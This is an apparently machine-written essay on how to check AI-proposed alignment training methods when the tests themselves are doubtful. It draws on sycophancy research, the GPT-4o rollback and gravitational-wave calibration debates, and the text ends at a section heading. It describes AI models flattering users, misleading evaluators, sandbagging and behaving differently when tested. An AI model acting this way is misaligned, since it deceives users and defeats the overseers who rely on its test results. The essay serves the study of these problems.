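# Checking an AI-proposed alignment training method by testing the models it produces

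## The problem: a training method checked by tests that are themselves in doubt

AI alignment is the work of making AI models behave, and keep behaving, as their developers and users intend. AI systems now do some of that work themselves. Such a system can produce a plan for training its own successors, along with an assurance that they will be aligned. The natural way to check the assurance is to train a model according to the plan and test it. But no test of alignment is yet known to be reliable, and existing tests often rely on the same judges, feedback and assumptions as the plan.

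Developers might allow the AI that proposes the method only to answer questions, with no internet connection and no way to run code, so that people write the training code, run it and test the result. The AI could still have a large influence through its answers. Jan Leike, in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), wrote that alignment research done by AI needs more intense scrutiny than other work, because it would shape the next generation of AI systems and so offers an AI a path to power over people. Even an AI with no bad intent could misunderstand what makes models honest, leaving its developers with a method that may not work and no sure way to find out.

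### A method for making a model honest

Suppose developers ask an AI, the *proposer*, how to train a model that does not lie. It suggests collecting 50,000 questions, having the model write two answers to each, having a second AI model pick the more honest answer in each pair, and adjusting the first model to make answers like the chosen ones more likely. This whole recipe for changing a model's behaviour is a *training method*. It has an objective (answers that the second model picks), data (the questions and the pairs of answers) and a procedure (the repeated adjustment). The model that the method produces is the *successor*.

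The developers now want to know whether the successor is honest. An *alignment evaluation* is any test meant to show that a model behaves as intended and will continue to. The simplest one here is a fixed list of 500 new questions. A *judge*, either a person or an AI model, scores the answers. An *audit* is less structured, with an investigator who talks to the successor over many turns, gives it tasks, and follows up on whatever looks odd.

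A *held-out test* is one that nobody used either to train the model or to choose the training method. Suppose the proposer offers forty variants of its recipe and the developers keep the variant whose successor scores best on the 500 questions. Those questions are no longer held out, even though none of them were in the training data, because the developers used them to choose the variant. Part of its high score may be due to luck or a good fit to those particular questions, and the developers would need fresh questions to find out how much.

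Honesty is a good example because it is harder to test than it looks. For many questions, the developers have the *ground truth*, a correct answer they know independently of the judge. But being honest means saying what you believe is true, so a wrong answer may be a lie or a mistake. A right answer to an easy question also gives little evidence of what the model would do when it could benefit from a lie and nobody could catch it.

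### Where the plan came from

OpenAI published the basic plan in August 2022 in *Our approach to alignment research*, by Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu. The plan had three stages: train models on human feedback, train models to help people evaluate other models, and finally train models to do alignment research. The resulting systems would work with people to make their own successors more aligned. Over time, people would spend more of their time reviewing research and less producing it.

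The plan depends on a belief that the three authors stated openly, that evaluating alignment research is substantially easier than producing it. Leike's December 2022 essay argued for this at length, using NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, as one example. He estimated that a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write and about 12 to review, yet separate reviewing committees agree on acceptance 77% of the time. This agreement shows that quick reviews detect something real about the papers, but the committees could still be wrong, since reviewers who share a blind spot will also agree.

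Leike allowed for exceptions. Work designed to mislead may be much harder to evaluate than ordinary work. For instance, someone can plant a hidden behaviour in a model by controlling only the random numbers used in training, and a reviewer who doesn't know this trick would miss it when reading the code. Leike also left open how much easier evaluation remains when the evaluator can't test the work, as when a reviewer won't run code before knowing it is safe.

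In July 2023 OpenAI set up a programme to carry out the plan. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, with a fifth of the computing power the company had secured and four years to solve the problem. The goal was to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher. The team would develop a training method for it and validate the resulting model with automated searches for bad behaviour and suspicious internal workings. It would then check these tests by deliberately training misaligned models and confirming that its techniques detected them.

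By late 2026, AI systems had made considerable progress in doing research. OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. However, The Rundown AI noted in *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) that researchers had also changed what they delegated. Anthropic's Claude models led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervised.

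Most of this is research on AI in general. Reuters reported in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) that safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's research computing in a sample week in July, and 12% of the computing for research carried out by AI. Still, an automated AI researcher can also be an automated alignment researcher, as OpenAI observed in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026). Anthropic published experiments with AI-proposed alignment methods in April and August 2026. At OpenAI, according to the same OpenAI post, people still choose the priorities and judge which results to pursue. The main human task is therefore judging the research, as anticipated in the 2022 plan.

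### The circle

The developers in the example want to show that the training method produces honest models. Their evidence is that a successor trained this way passed the tests. This evidence supports the claim only if the tests would probably have flagged the successor had the method failed. To judge whether they would have, the developers need to know how to detect misalignment, which is part of the same unsolved problem the method is meant to solve.

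An argument with a doubtful premise can become circular when the developers try to defend that premise. They might trust a judge because it scored earlier models correctly, and believe those scores were correct because another judge or test agreed, or because the judge itself came from a training method they trust. That method may be an earlier version of the one being tested. Unless this chain of reasons reaches something they can check on other grounds, such as a fault they planted themselves, it leads back to the claim they set out to support.

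The observation also concerns only one successor from one training run, whereas the claim covers every model that anyone will train this way, including larger ones.

In *Declare and Justify* (2024), Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart found the same logical gap in tests of whether a model *can* do something dangerous. When a model fails such a test, developers conclude that it lacks the ability. Barnett and Thiergart listed the assumptions behind this conclusion: the testers have thought of every route to harm, any dangerous model would be able to do the test tasks, and the testers have drawn out the model's full ability, which they will not have done if it underperforms on purpose. Many of these assumptions could not be well justified when they wrote, particularly for models acting autonomously, and they concluded that without such justification nobody should use evaluations to argue that a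 system is safe. The problem is worse for alignment tests, because they concern what a model would choose to do, and a model may choose differently under test.

Developers could try to solve this problem by having AI systems invent better tests. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider almost exactly this case in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, where they argue more broadly that AI-run alignment research could yield convincing but badly mistaken safety assessments. Developers want the AI to design experiments that reveal whether a model is honest. Nobody can score that skill directly, so they train the AI on a stand-in that is easy to score, predicting the results of existing honesty evaluations. If those evaluations do not measure honesty reliably, the AI becomes good at predicting an unreliable measurement, and the original doubt about the tests now applies to the AI's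 ability to design new ones. Bowkis and colleagues leave two ways forward: a theory good enough to predict how training on the stand-in will carry over to the real task, or a better way to evaluate the real task. Both are open research problems.

### Four ways in which a test can depend on what it tests

"The tests are in doubt" covers several different faults. It is worth separating them, because a cure for one can leave the others untouched.

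Training and testing may use the same signal. In the example, the AI model that picked the more honest answer of each pair during training might also score the answers to the 500 test questions. If it wrongly rates hesitant answers as more honest, training will produce a hesitant model, and that model will score well on the test.

Even a new judge may share false beliefs with the successor it judges. If both grew out of the same base model and absorbed the same falsehoods from the same data, the judge will see nothing wrong when the successor asserts one. OpenAI acknowledged in its 2022 plan that using AI to help with evaluation can amplify even subtle biases in the assistant. The practice is now common. Anthropic used it to estimate that Claude leads 26% of the company's internal AI research and development work, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 described in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*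 (2026). The company drew up a list of about 15,000 tasks from internal records, Claude studied how people and AI had carried them out, and a separate Claude model graded the degree of automation. The figure may well be sound, but it cannot show whether Claude overrates Claude's share of the work.

The proposer may have influenced the tests. If it wrote both the 500 questions and the recipe, both will reflect the same idea of honesty, and anything that idea leaves out will be missing from both. If it only saw the questions, it could still fit the recipe to them, intentionally or not. Bowkis and colleagues expect research agents to eventually devise their own measures of alignment, and a flaw in such a measure would then affect all later work that optimises against it.

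Lastly, the tested model can affect the result. A successor that recognises a test, which researchers call *evaluation awareness*, may answer more carefully than it would elsewhere. Something as simple as a file name can reveal the test. Bowkis and colleagues imagine a research agent that saves a test for covert scheming as "scheming_test.py", where the model under test can read the name. OpenAI acknowledged the danger in 2023, in a footnote to its Superalignment announcement. The footnote listed models' inability to detect and undermine their supervision among the assumptions that might break down.

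These faults can occur alone or together. Using a judge from another company avoids having one from the same model family, but it doesn't stop the successor from noticing that it is being tested. Hiding the questions from the proposer prevents it from fitting the recipe to them, but the judge may still share the successor's false beliefs. A proposer that can only answer questions and never sees the tests has little chance to shape them, though its developers may still score the successor with the judge recommended in its recipe.

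### An empty check and a dependent one

A test with any of these faults can still be useful, unless its result would have been the same whether or not the model was aligned.

Suppose there are 100 proposed methods, of which 50 give honest successors and 50 do not. If a test passes everything, half of the methods that pass are good, the same proportion as before testing. A test that fails every tenth model at random is no more informative, even though it sometimes returns a "no". Now take a test that flags 30 of the 50 dishonest successors and, wrongly, 5 of the 50 honest ones. Its *sensitivity*, the probability of flagging a model that has the fault, is 60%. Its *false-alarm rate*, the probability of flagging a model that does not, is 10%. Sixty-five successors pass, 45 of them honest, so a pass on even this mediocre test raises the probability that a successor is honest from 50% to about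 69%. A pass is evidence that a model is good only if the test fails bad models more often than good ones.

Dependence usually makes a test miss some faults while still catching others. Suppose the 30 dishonest successors that the test caught were telling plain lies, and the 20 it missed were telling lies that the judge marks as true. The test then works well for plain lies but can't detect the other kind, however many times we run it.

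If the same judge also supplied the training signal, training would remove the plain lies, which the judge can detect, and leave the believable ones. The dishonest successors that reach the test would then be mostly of the kind it cannot catch, so the 60% that the developers measured on an ordinary mixture would no longer apply. This is the most serious drawback of using one signal for both training and testing. The test could still be useful for detecting crude training failures, since a successor could well fail it after a run with a bug in the code, bad data or a procedure that never takes hold. A pass is therefore decent evidence that the training reached its target, but almost no evidence about whether that target was honesty.

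The practical question about any alignment evaluation is therefore which faults it could have caught. One way to find out is the Superalignment team's approach of deliberately giving a model a fault and seeing whether the test finds it. The result applies to faults like the planted one, and how far it extends to others is a matter of judgement.

### Why claims about capability are easier to check

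If the proposer had instead offered a way to make models better at programming, the developers would have much less to worry about. If the method failed, the successor's programs would crash or give wrong output, and its users would complain. A bad test of programming ability would waste some time and money before the developers discovered the flaw through the model's use.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls the easiest kind of evaluation "number-go-up", where the evaluator asks whether a clear quantitative measure improved. Much capabilities research can be evaluated this way. METR, an independent evaluator, could therefore measure Anthropic's progress in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), reporting that the company's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at about 1.9 times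 their historical rate. Mathematics is also easier to check, because other people can go through an argument line by line. When OpenAI released a large batch of AI-written mathematics on October 6, 2026, a sign error came to light quickly, and the company withdrew three manuscripts the next day.

The difference between capabilities and alignment is one of degree. Capability failures can also be hard to notice. Leike's essay discusses an AI-designed drug whose side effects would appear too slowly for human trials to catch. And many alignment failures are easy to see. Bowkis and colleagues, who are pessimistic about the general plan, grant that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch, because the models tend to write out their intentions while reasoning or deceive in obvious ways. Carlsmith thinks much alignment research resembles ordinary experimental science, which people have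 a fairly good record of evaluating. He thinks AI systems could safely do a great deal of this research and use it to improve the evaluation of the rest.

The remaining kind of failure gives no sign in ordinary use. A successor that lies only when the stakes are high and nobody can check will work well while the stakes are low. Its developers cannot put it in a position to do serious harm just to see what it does. In most fields, people correct a wrong conclusion after something built on it fails. Bowkis and colleagues point out that alignment cannot safely rely on this process, because an overly favourable assessment may lead a developer to deploy a misaligned model before anyone finds the error.

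## A past case: training on human preferences and testing by human preferences

For several years, developers trained language models on people's choices between answers, then tested them largely by the same kind of choices. People, not an AI, devised this training method, but it is the best-documented case of training and testing with the same signal. The resulting models showed *sycophancy*, telling users what they wanted to hear at the expense of what was true or good for them.

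### How preference feedback works

Some goals are easier to recognise than to write down. For example, nobody has a formula for a good summary, but most people can pick the better of two. *Preference feedback* turns such choices into a training signal. Christiano, Leike and colleagues made it practical for simulated robots and Atari games in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), and OpenAI later applied the same steps to text.

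The model first produces two or more answers to the same question, and a person marks the better one. After collecting thousands of these choices, developers fit a *reward model*, a second model that gives any answer a single number, its reward. The fit uses a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two answers, the probability that a person prefers A is

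$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B)=\frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)}+e^{r(B)}}$$

The predicted probability that a person prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. Equal rewards give each response a 50% chance of being chosen. A difference of 0.4 gives the higher-reward response about a 60% chance, and a difference of 2 gives it about 88%. Chess ratings work on the same principle. Developers adjust the reward model until its predictions fit the recorded choices as well as possible.

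In the last step, the original model writes many new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score when the model drifts far from its starting point, because the reward model is unreliable on answers unlike those it was trained on.

Whether an answer is true affects its reward only by affecting which answer raters choose. Suppose users ask questions and mention a mistaken belief about each answer, and the model can either correct them or agree. The raters don't know the right answers, and they choose the wrong answer that agrees with the user 60% of the time. By the formula, the reward for agreeing is then about 0.41 higher than the reward for correcting, so training makes the model more likely to agree.

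Suppose the model corrected 800 of the 1,000 users before training and corrects 300 afterwards. Its accuracy on these questions has fallen from 80% to 30%, but its average reward has risen from 0.08 to 0.28, counting a correction as zero. Raters comparing the two models see a real difference on 500 questions and choose the new model's answer on 300 of them. They split evenly on the other 500, so the new model wins 55% of all comparisons.

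More raters would not help. A larger sample only measures the 60% more precisely, and a majority vote would be wrong more often than a single rater. If five raters each independently choose the wrong answer 60% of the time, the majority chooses it 68% of the time. Counting correct answers instead would reveal the fault immediately.

### How developers measured success

Christiano and colleagues trained agents on human preferences but could test them against an independent measure, the true score. Contractors compared video clips of one or two seconds, while the games and simulators recorded the score, which the agents never saw. With 700 comparisons on the robot tasks, the agents performed nearly as well as agents trained on the true score. Results on the Atari games were more mixed. The score also revealed that when the researchers collected comparisons only at the start of training, an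 agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to rallies that went on indefinitely. The researchers relied on watching the result only when a new behaviour, such as a robot's backflip, had no score.

Text usually had no true score. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarise Reddit posts and defined the goal as summaries that were as good as possible in the researchers' own judgement. Their main result was that people preferred their smaller model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times as large that had only learned to imitate examples. They also checked that hired raters agreed with the researchers, estimated how much of the gain came from longer summaries, and had raters score accuracy separately.

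The preference test also showed that when the team trained harder against an early reward model, people liked the summaries less, and eventually the reward model's scores ran opposite to people's choices. New human choices can therefore reveal where a reward model fails to match human preferences, but not where the people themselves are mistaken.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model, and called the result InstructGPT. Their main metric was again human preference. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's in 85% of comparisons. New raters, who had produced none of the training data, had similar preferences, so InstructGPT probably had not just learned the tastes of the 40 contractors who produced that data, but it could still have learned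 a bias that most people share. The training and test signals also differed somewhat, because raters prioritized helpfulness during training and truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation.

The InstructGPT team used several measures that did not depend on preference:

- **Truthfulness.** On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. People rated these answers, but they rated truth and not which answer they liked.
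- **Invented facts.** When a task supplied its own source text, InstructGPT added information missing from the text 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3. People judged this too.
- **Toxicity.** Automatic scoring helped to show about 25% fewer toxic outputs when the prompt asked for respect.
- **Public benchmarks with answer keys.** Performance fell on several, including reading comprehension and translation.

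The team largely repaired the benchmark losses by mixing ordinary text back into the training, but this made little difference to the raters' preferences. Scoring against answer keys had therefore revealed a loss that barely showed in the win rate. The team lacked a test comparing the model's answers to the same question from users with different opinions.

### How researchers found sycophancy

Ajeya Cotra warned in 2021 that training on human judgements could produce answers that appeal to evaluators but are wrong, as Sharma, Tong and colleagues recount in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). The following year, Ethan Perez and colleagues demonstrated sycophancy with multiple-choice questions. In each question, the user stated a view, for example on politics or philosophy, when introducing themselves, and the models' answers leaned towards that view.

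It remained unclear whether this happened in ordinary use. Sharma and colleagues tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta on free-form tasks. They took questions with known answers, some from TruthfulQA, and added a sentence in which the user tentatively suggested an answer. A wrong suggestion reduced accuracy by up to 27%. In another test, the user replied to the assistant's answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. The researchers also asked the assistants to analyze famous poems, naming the wrong poet for each. The assistants often repeated the error, although they could name the true poet when asked.

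A fourth test needed no correct answers. Sharma and colleagues asked models for feedback on arguments, poems and solutions to maths problems, varying only whether the user claimed to like the text, dislike it or have written it. The feedback was more positive when the user claimed to like the text or have written it, and less positive when the user claimed to dislike it. These claims don't change the quality of a text, so the test could reveal the bias without anyone knowing how good the text was. GPT-4 judged which feedback was more positive. An AI judge can have biases of its own, but a general preference for long comments, for example, would affect both versions of the feedback alike.

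The researchers then looked for the cause in the training data. They had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of answers by 23 features and fitted a statistical model to predict which answer people had chosen. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, although people also favoured truthful answers. In a further experiment on 266 common misconceptions, the reward model for Claude 2 scored a persuasive answer endorsing the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained the error above the endorsement, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored the endorsement higher 45% of the time. Crowd workers with no internet access also tended to prefer the explained correction, but did so less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The raters in the worked example are wrong 60% of the time, so they are less accurate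 than real raters judging a well-explained correction of an ordinary misconception.

Preference feedback is only part of the cause of sycophancy. Claude 2 was already sycophantic before its reinforcement learning began, and only some forms of sycophancy increased during it. When Sharma and colleagues separately had the reward model pick the best of up to 32 answers, two forms decreased. Still, a reward model that strongly penalised sycophancy should have removed it during training, and this one did not.

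### Evaluators who became wrong more often

Training a model on people's approval could also make people worse at judging its answers. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for the procedure above.) They trained models on two tasks with answer keys, answering questions about long stories and solving programming problems. Paid evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer about a story and ten to judge a program, and they didn't know whether it came from the model before or after training.

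Evaluators' approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness barely improved. For the story questions, the team tried two reward models, one trained on judgements from this task and one on general chat preferences. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, because evaluators tended to check programs with a few simple tests.

| Training reward | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
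|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward model | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After training, the models invented more convincing evidence for wrong answers and wrote faulty programs that passed every test the evaluators thought of. Wen and colleagues tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model with a planted fault, but it did little better than chance on their own model.

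These results have a serious weakness. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, reports that the experiment's code cut the stories so short that the answers to 86–88% of the questions could no longer be determined. The reward model was never given the story. A model in that position can hardly learn more than how to sound right. Wen told the critics that withholding the story from the reward model was deliberate, because human judges in earlier work had not seen the whole story either. The critics replied that those judges had other aids.

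Chandna and colleagues reran the setting with the general reward model, using full stories and a newer language model, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They did not rerun the other two settings or repeat the human study, and they accept that optimising for human feedback can create an incentive to mislead. The original experiment is still good evidence that evaluators get worse when training rewards persuasion and has little means of rewarding truth, though it tells us little about how often normal preference training works this way. Developers can start examining their own training by checking that the judge has access to the facts it needs.

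### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A year and a half after Sharma and colleagues published their tests, OpenAI released a plainly sycophantic model. The company finished rolling out the model, an update to GPT-4o, on April 25, 2025. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

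OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in unusual detail how the update came to be released. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

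The model did well on OpenAI's fixed test sets, which covered mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness. It also did well in an A/B test, in which a small share of users tried the new version. OpenAI judges such tests by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, so the A/B test relied partly on the same kind of rating that had just been added to the training. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, but the testers did not explicitly flag it in their hands-on testing because some of them were more concerned about the change in tone and style. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, even though the company's rules for model behaviour discourage it.

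OpenAI put the good test results ahead of the testers' unease, and later called this "the wrong call". It then began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even where the evidence is qualitative and the A/B results are good. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight and, in some cases, to let volunteers try models early. The testers' impression was vague, but it was more useful than another favourable rating because it didn't depend on the user preferences used to train and test the model.

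### Measuring sycophancy in 2026

Researchers have since begun to trace where in training the behaviour appears. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, measured 13 open models from five families, at stages from the base model, which has only learned to predict text, to the released assistant. They found two kinds of sycophancy with different origins. One, dropping a stated answer when the user objects, was largely absent from base models and present in every model with further training. When the objection named an alternative, most of those models abandoned firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. Further training includes imitating example answers as well as preference feedback, so the pattern doesn't show how much of this sycophancy comes from preferences. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) likewise describes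 the earlier evidence as mostly observational, often leaving it unclear whether the reward model, the optimisation procedure or their interaction caused the increase.

A single sycophancy score may also combine several faults. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, studied three proposed modes of sycophancy in 948 situations involving social pressure. A classifier using the output text identified the mode only 57.8% of the time, but the modes were perfectly separable in the model's internal activity from the fourteenth layer onward. Two training methods could therefore lower the same score by changing different things inside the model. This matters for judging AI-proposed methods because sycophancy was one of the ten targets in Anthropic's August 2026 study.

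*Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) identified five main ways of measuring sycophancy and found that current research does not evaluate how people perceive it. Leaving people's reactions out of the test protects it from raters' bias towards agreement, but the test then doesn't show whether users would find a lower-scoring model less fawning.

### Did the circle hide the fault?

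A pessimist can argue that using human preferences for both training and testing let overly agreeable models reach the public. From 2020 onwards, developers reported win rates, which could not have exposed a model's preference for agreement if the raters shared it. All five assistants that Sharma and colleagues tested in 2023 had this fault, and all were already in public use. Even in 2025, when suitable tests were available, OpenAI gave favourable user ratings more weight than its own experts' doubts.

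An optimist can point out that the problem was easy to detect. Cotra anticipated it by thinking about the training signal, and Perez and colleagues demonstrated it the same year the InstructGPT paper appeared. Sharma and colleagues tested for it without a theory of honesty or a better judge. One of their question sets was TruthfulQA, which OpenAI had already used on InstructGPT, and the decisive change was adding a sentence that gave the user's opinion.

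The dates support the optimist's view that the fault was not hard to discover. In the GPT-4o episode, the developer's failure was mainly not running a known kind of test, which is easier to fix than not having one. But sycophancy was easy to look for because it showed up in ordinary conversations, on questions with known answers, and the models did nothing evident to conceal it. Testers would have none of these advantages with a successor that lies only when the stakes are high and nobody can check.

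The case suggests a check for developers who want an honest model. Before trusting a win rate, they can ask what their judge rewards besides honesty, such as hesitant wording or agreement with the user, and build a test in which the honest answer lacks that feature and a dishonest answer has it. This works for any bias that somebody thinks to look for.

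## How scientists validate an instrument when no better one exists

Researchers detected sycophancy by comparing a model's answers with answers they already knew. For a subtler fault, developers may have nothing to compare with and must then decide whether to trust the test. Scientists have faced this problem when building the first instrument of its kind. Physicists searching for gravitational waves disagreed for years about whose detector worked. Thermometer makers developed a reliable scale without a correct thermometer to copy.

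### Joseph Weber's gravitational waves

Einstein's general theory of relativity predicts that accelerating masses produce gravitational waves, which are tiny ripples in space. Joseph Weber, a physicist at the University of Maryland, tried to detect them with aluminium bars five feet long, which a passing wave should set ringing. Heat also makes a bar vibrate, so he placed two bars about 700 miles apart and looked for coincidences, or jolts that occurred in both at once. In 1969 he announced that he had found gravitational waves, having recorded 17 significant coincidences in 81 days (Bartusiak, 2000, *Bars and Measures*). When his team added a time delay to one bar's signal, the number of coincidences fell, which suggested that they were not all due to chance.

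Weber reported gravity waves about a thousand times as often as theory predicted, according to the physicist and historian of science Allan Franklin in *Gravity Waves and Neutrinos* (2010). If the waves came from the centre of our galaxy, as Weber believed, the galaxy would have used up its mass long ago at that rate. Six other groups looked for the waves and found none.

Weber answered that these groups had not built the same instrument and should first reproduce "the experiment that is known to work". But they doubted that his experiment worked. Groups in Munich and Frascati then built detectors that closely matched his design. In one 150-day test they found nothing, although Weber's results implied at least one pulse a day.

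### The experimenter's regress

The sociologist Harry Collins began studying these physicists in 1972. In his book *Changing Order* (1985) he used their dispute to describe the *experimenter's regress*. To find out whether detectable gravitational waves reach Earth, physicists need a good detector. A good detector is one that gives the correct result, but they don't know the correct result until they have used a good detector.

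The regress causes no trouble when everyone agrees on what success looks like. Collins had also studied a type of laser so hard to build that even an experienced builder struggled to get a second one working. But nobody argued about whether a particular laser worked, because a working one could vaporise concrete, as Franklin and Collins explain in a joint 2016 paper. Testing whether an AI can program is usually like testing the laser.

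Weber's critics had no such sign. In *Gravitational waves and scientific realism*, Collins (2018) stresses that experiments depend on tacit knowledge, skills that people cannot fully write down. So when a physicist found no waves, there might have been none to find, or the physicist might have run the experiment badly.

Collins's interviews suggested that physicists relied on other kinds of evidence. *Detecting Gravitational Radiation*, Tim Elmo Feiten's guide to Collins's chapter, lists the reasons they gave for trusting or doubting an experiment, including the experimenter's personality, the prestige of the university and even nationality. Weber criticised all six negative experiments, and some of his critics found fault with five of them. Collins concluded that no set of scientific criteria could establish who was right. Feiten questions this inference because people may give poor reasons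 even when good ones are available.

In Collins's account, the dispute ended partly through persuasion. Richard Garwin, a physicist at IBM, set out to settle it with a small detector and a forceful paper. A member of his group told Collins that an ordinary paper reporting no signal "would have just sunk without trace".

### Franklin's reply

Franklin argued that physicists rejected Weber's claim for good scientific reasons, an important one being calibration, which means giving an instrument a signal of known size and checking that it registers. The critics had done this with their bars. *Electronics for the IBM Gravity Wave Detector* (Levine and Garwin, 1975) describes a test in which an electrical device applied 100 pulses to the bar at random times, each with three times the average energy that heat gives the bar. The normal analysis program, which had no information about the timing,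 found 98 of them. In 27 days of ordinary operation, the detector recorded only one pulse well above the noise.

Levine and Garwin also looked for false alarms. When they connected their recorder to a signal generator instead of the bar, it registered about one large jolt a day. They traced these jolts to a design flaw and fixed it. Without this check, they could have recorded false events about as often as Weber's group was at one stage reporting waves. They also tested the analysis program on artificial data produced by a separate set of programs and found several bugs.

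The disagreement could also have come from how physicists analysed the data. Weber used a different method from his critics to pick signals out of the noise, so the critics ran his method on their own data, and still found nothing. According to Franklin, neither Weber nor the critics could detect calibration pulses with Weber's method. Weber's work also contained plain errors. A programming mistake accounted for nearly all the coincidences he reported over one five-day period. He also claimed coincidences with a detector in Rochester, New York, but it later emerged that the two laboratories used different time standards. The recordings he had matched were made four hours apart, so those coincidences could not have been real signals.

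Franklin's reply rests on his more general account of why physicists trust an apparatus, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998). They can check that a new instrument reproduces known results, rule out other explanations, or rely on a well-tested theory of how the instrument works. Sometimes the results themselves are convincing. A poor telescope might have shown Galileo false spots of light near Jupiter, but it was unlikely to show spots that moved like a small planetary system. When microscopes that work on different physical principles show the same dots in a cell, it would be a remarkable coincidence if every microscope had produced them by mistake. Franklin claims that the physicists made a reasonable judgement from the evidence, not that any of these strategies guarantees a correct result or that a formal rule decided against Weber.

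### Does the test signal resemble the real one?

Collins replied that calibration assumes the artificial signal affects the instrument in nearly the same way as the real one. This assumption is usually too obvious to mention, but nobody had yet detected a gravitational wave. An electrical pulse acts on one end of the bar, whereas a wave acts on all of it. One physicist raised this objection at the time and tried to calibrate his detector with the gravity of a small rotating bar instead. Weber accepted the electrical pulses, though Collins thinks Weber could have defended his claim for longer by rejecting them.

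Franklin considers this a fair question, but he writes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics* that the test signal is clearly adequate in most experiments. Where its adequacy is less clear, he writes, physicists put considerable effort into establishing it.

Weber had suggested that a gravitational wave might release energy already stored in the bar, making the bar more sensitive than anyone had calculated. Ronald Drever's group in Glasgow tested this by injecting pulses that would be too weak to register without the stored energy. In two months, none registered. The group also injected five equal pulses in quick succession. If the first pulse had used up stored energy, it should have appeared larger than the last, but there was no significant difference.

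Weber could always suggest another reason why his critics had missed the waves, so logic alone could not end the regress. But other physicists could test the consequences of his suggestions, and he was running out of plausible ones. Drever argued in 1974 that the differences between the negative experiments closed most loopholes. This strong argument favours Franklin, but some of what happened next favours Collins. In 1976, after losing his credibility on the subject, Weber published evidence that his results did not depend on where he set the threshold for a signal, and Franklin found that no one tried to answer it.

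The two scholars now disagree less than they did. Collins says he never argued that Weber's critics were irrational or that replication is impossible. In their joint paper, they agree that social factors play some part in whether scientific results are accepted, and disagree mainly about historical method and what particular people intended.

### Blind injections at LIGO

Physicists later used test signals to test the whole research team. LIGO, a gravitational-wave observatory in the United States, uses lasers to measure minute changes in the lengths of its four-kilometre arms. In a *blind injection*, a few people secretly move the mirrors as a passing wave would. Everyone else knows that fakes are possible, but not whether a particular signal is one. *Gravity's Ghost* (Collins, 2011) describes hundreds of scientists trying to decide what to say about a possible discovery while suspecting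 that it was a fake.

The team nicknamed two of these fakes the "Equinox Event" and "Big Dog". In the 2010 Big Dog exercise, they drafted a paper announcing a discovery before they learned that the signal was fake. Such an exercise can test whether the software detects a signal and whether people interpret it correctly, which is harder to learn from a calibration that everyone knows about.

Blind injections do not remove Collins's objection. He found that the scientists still relied on assumptions they could not prove by calculation or logic. The people who design a fake signal must also decide what a real wave looks like, so finding the fake is only weak evidence that the scientists would detect waves of an unexpected shape. On September 14, 2015, LIGO detected a real wave, and mainstream physicists accepted the detection. Collins observes that physicists can now judge an experiment's competence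 by its results, as they could with the laser.

### How thermometers improved without a true one

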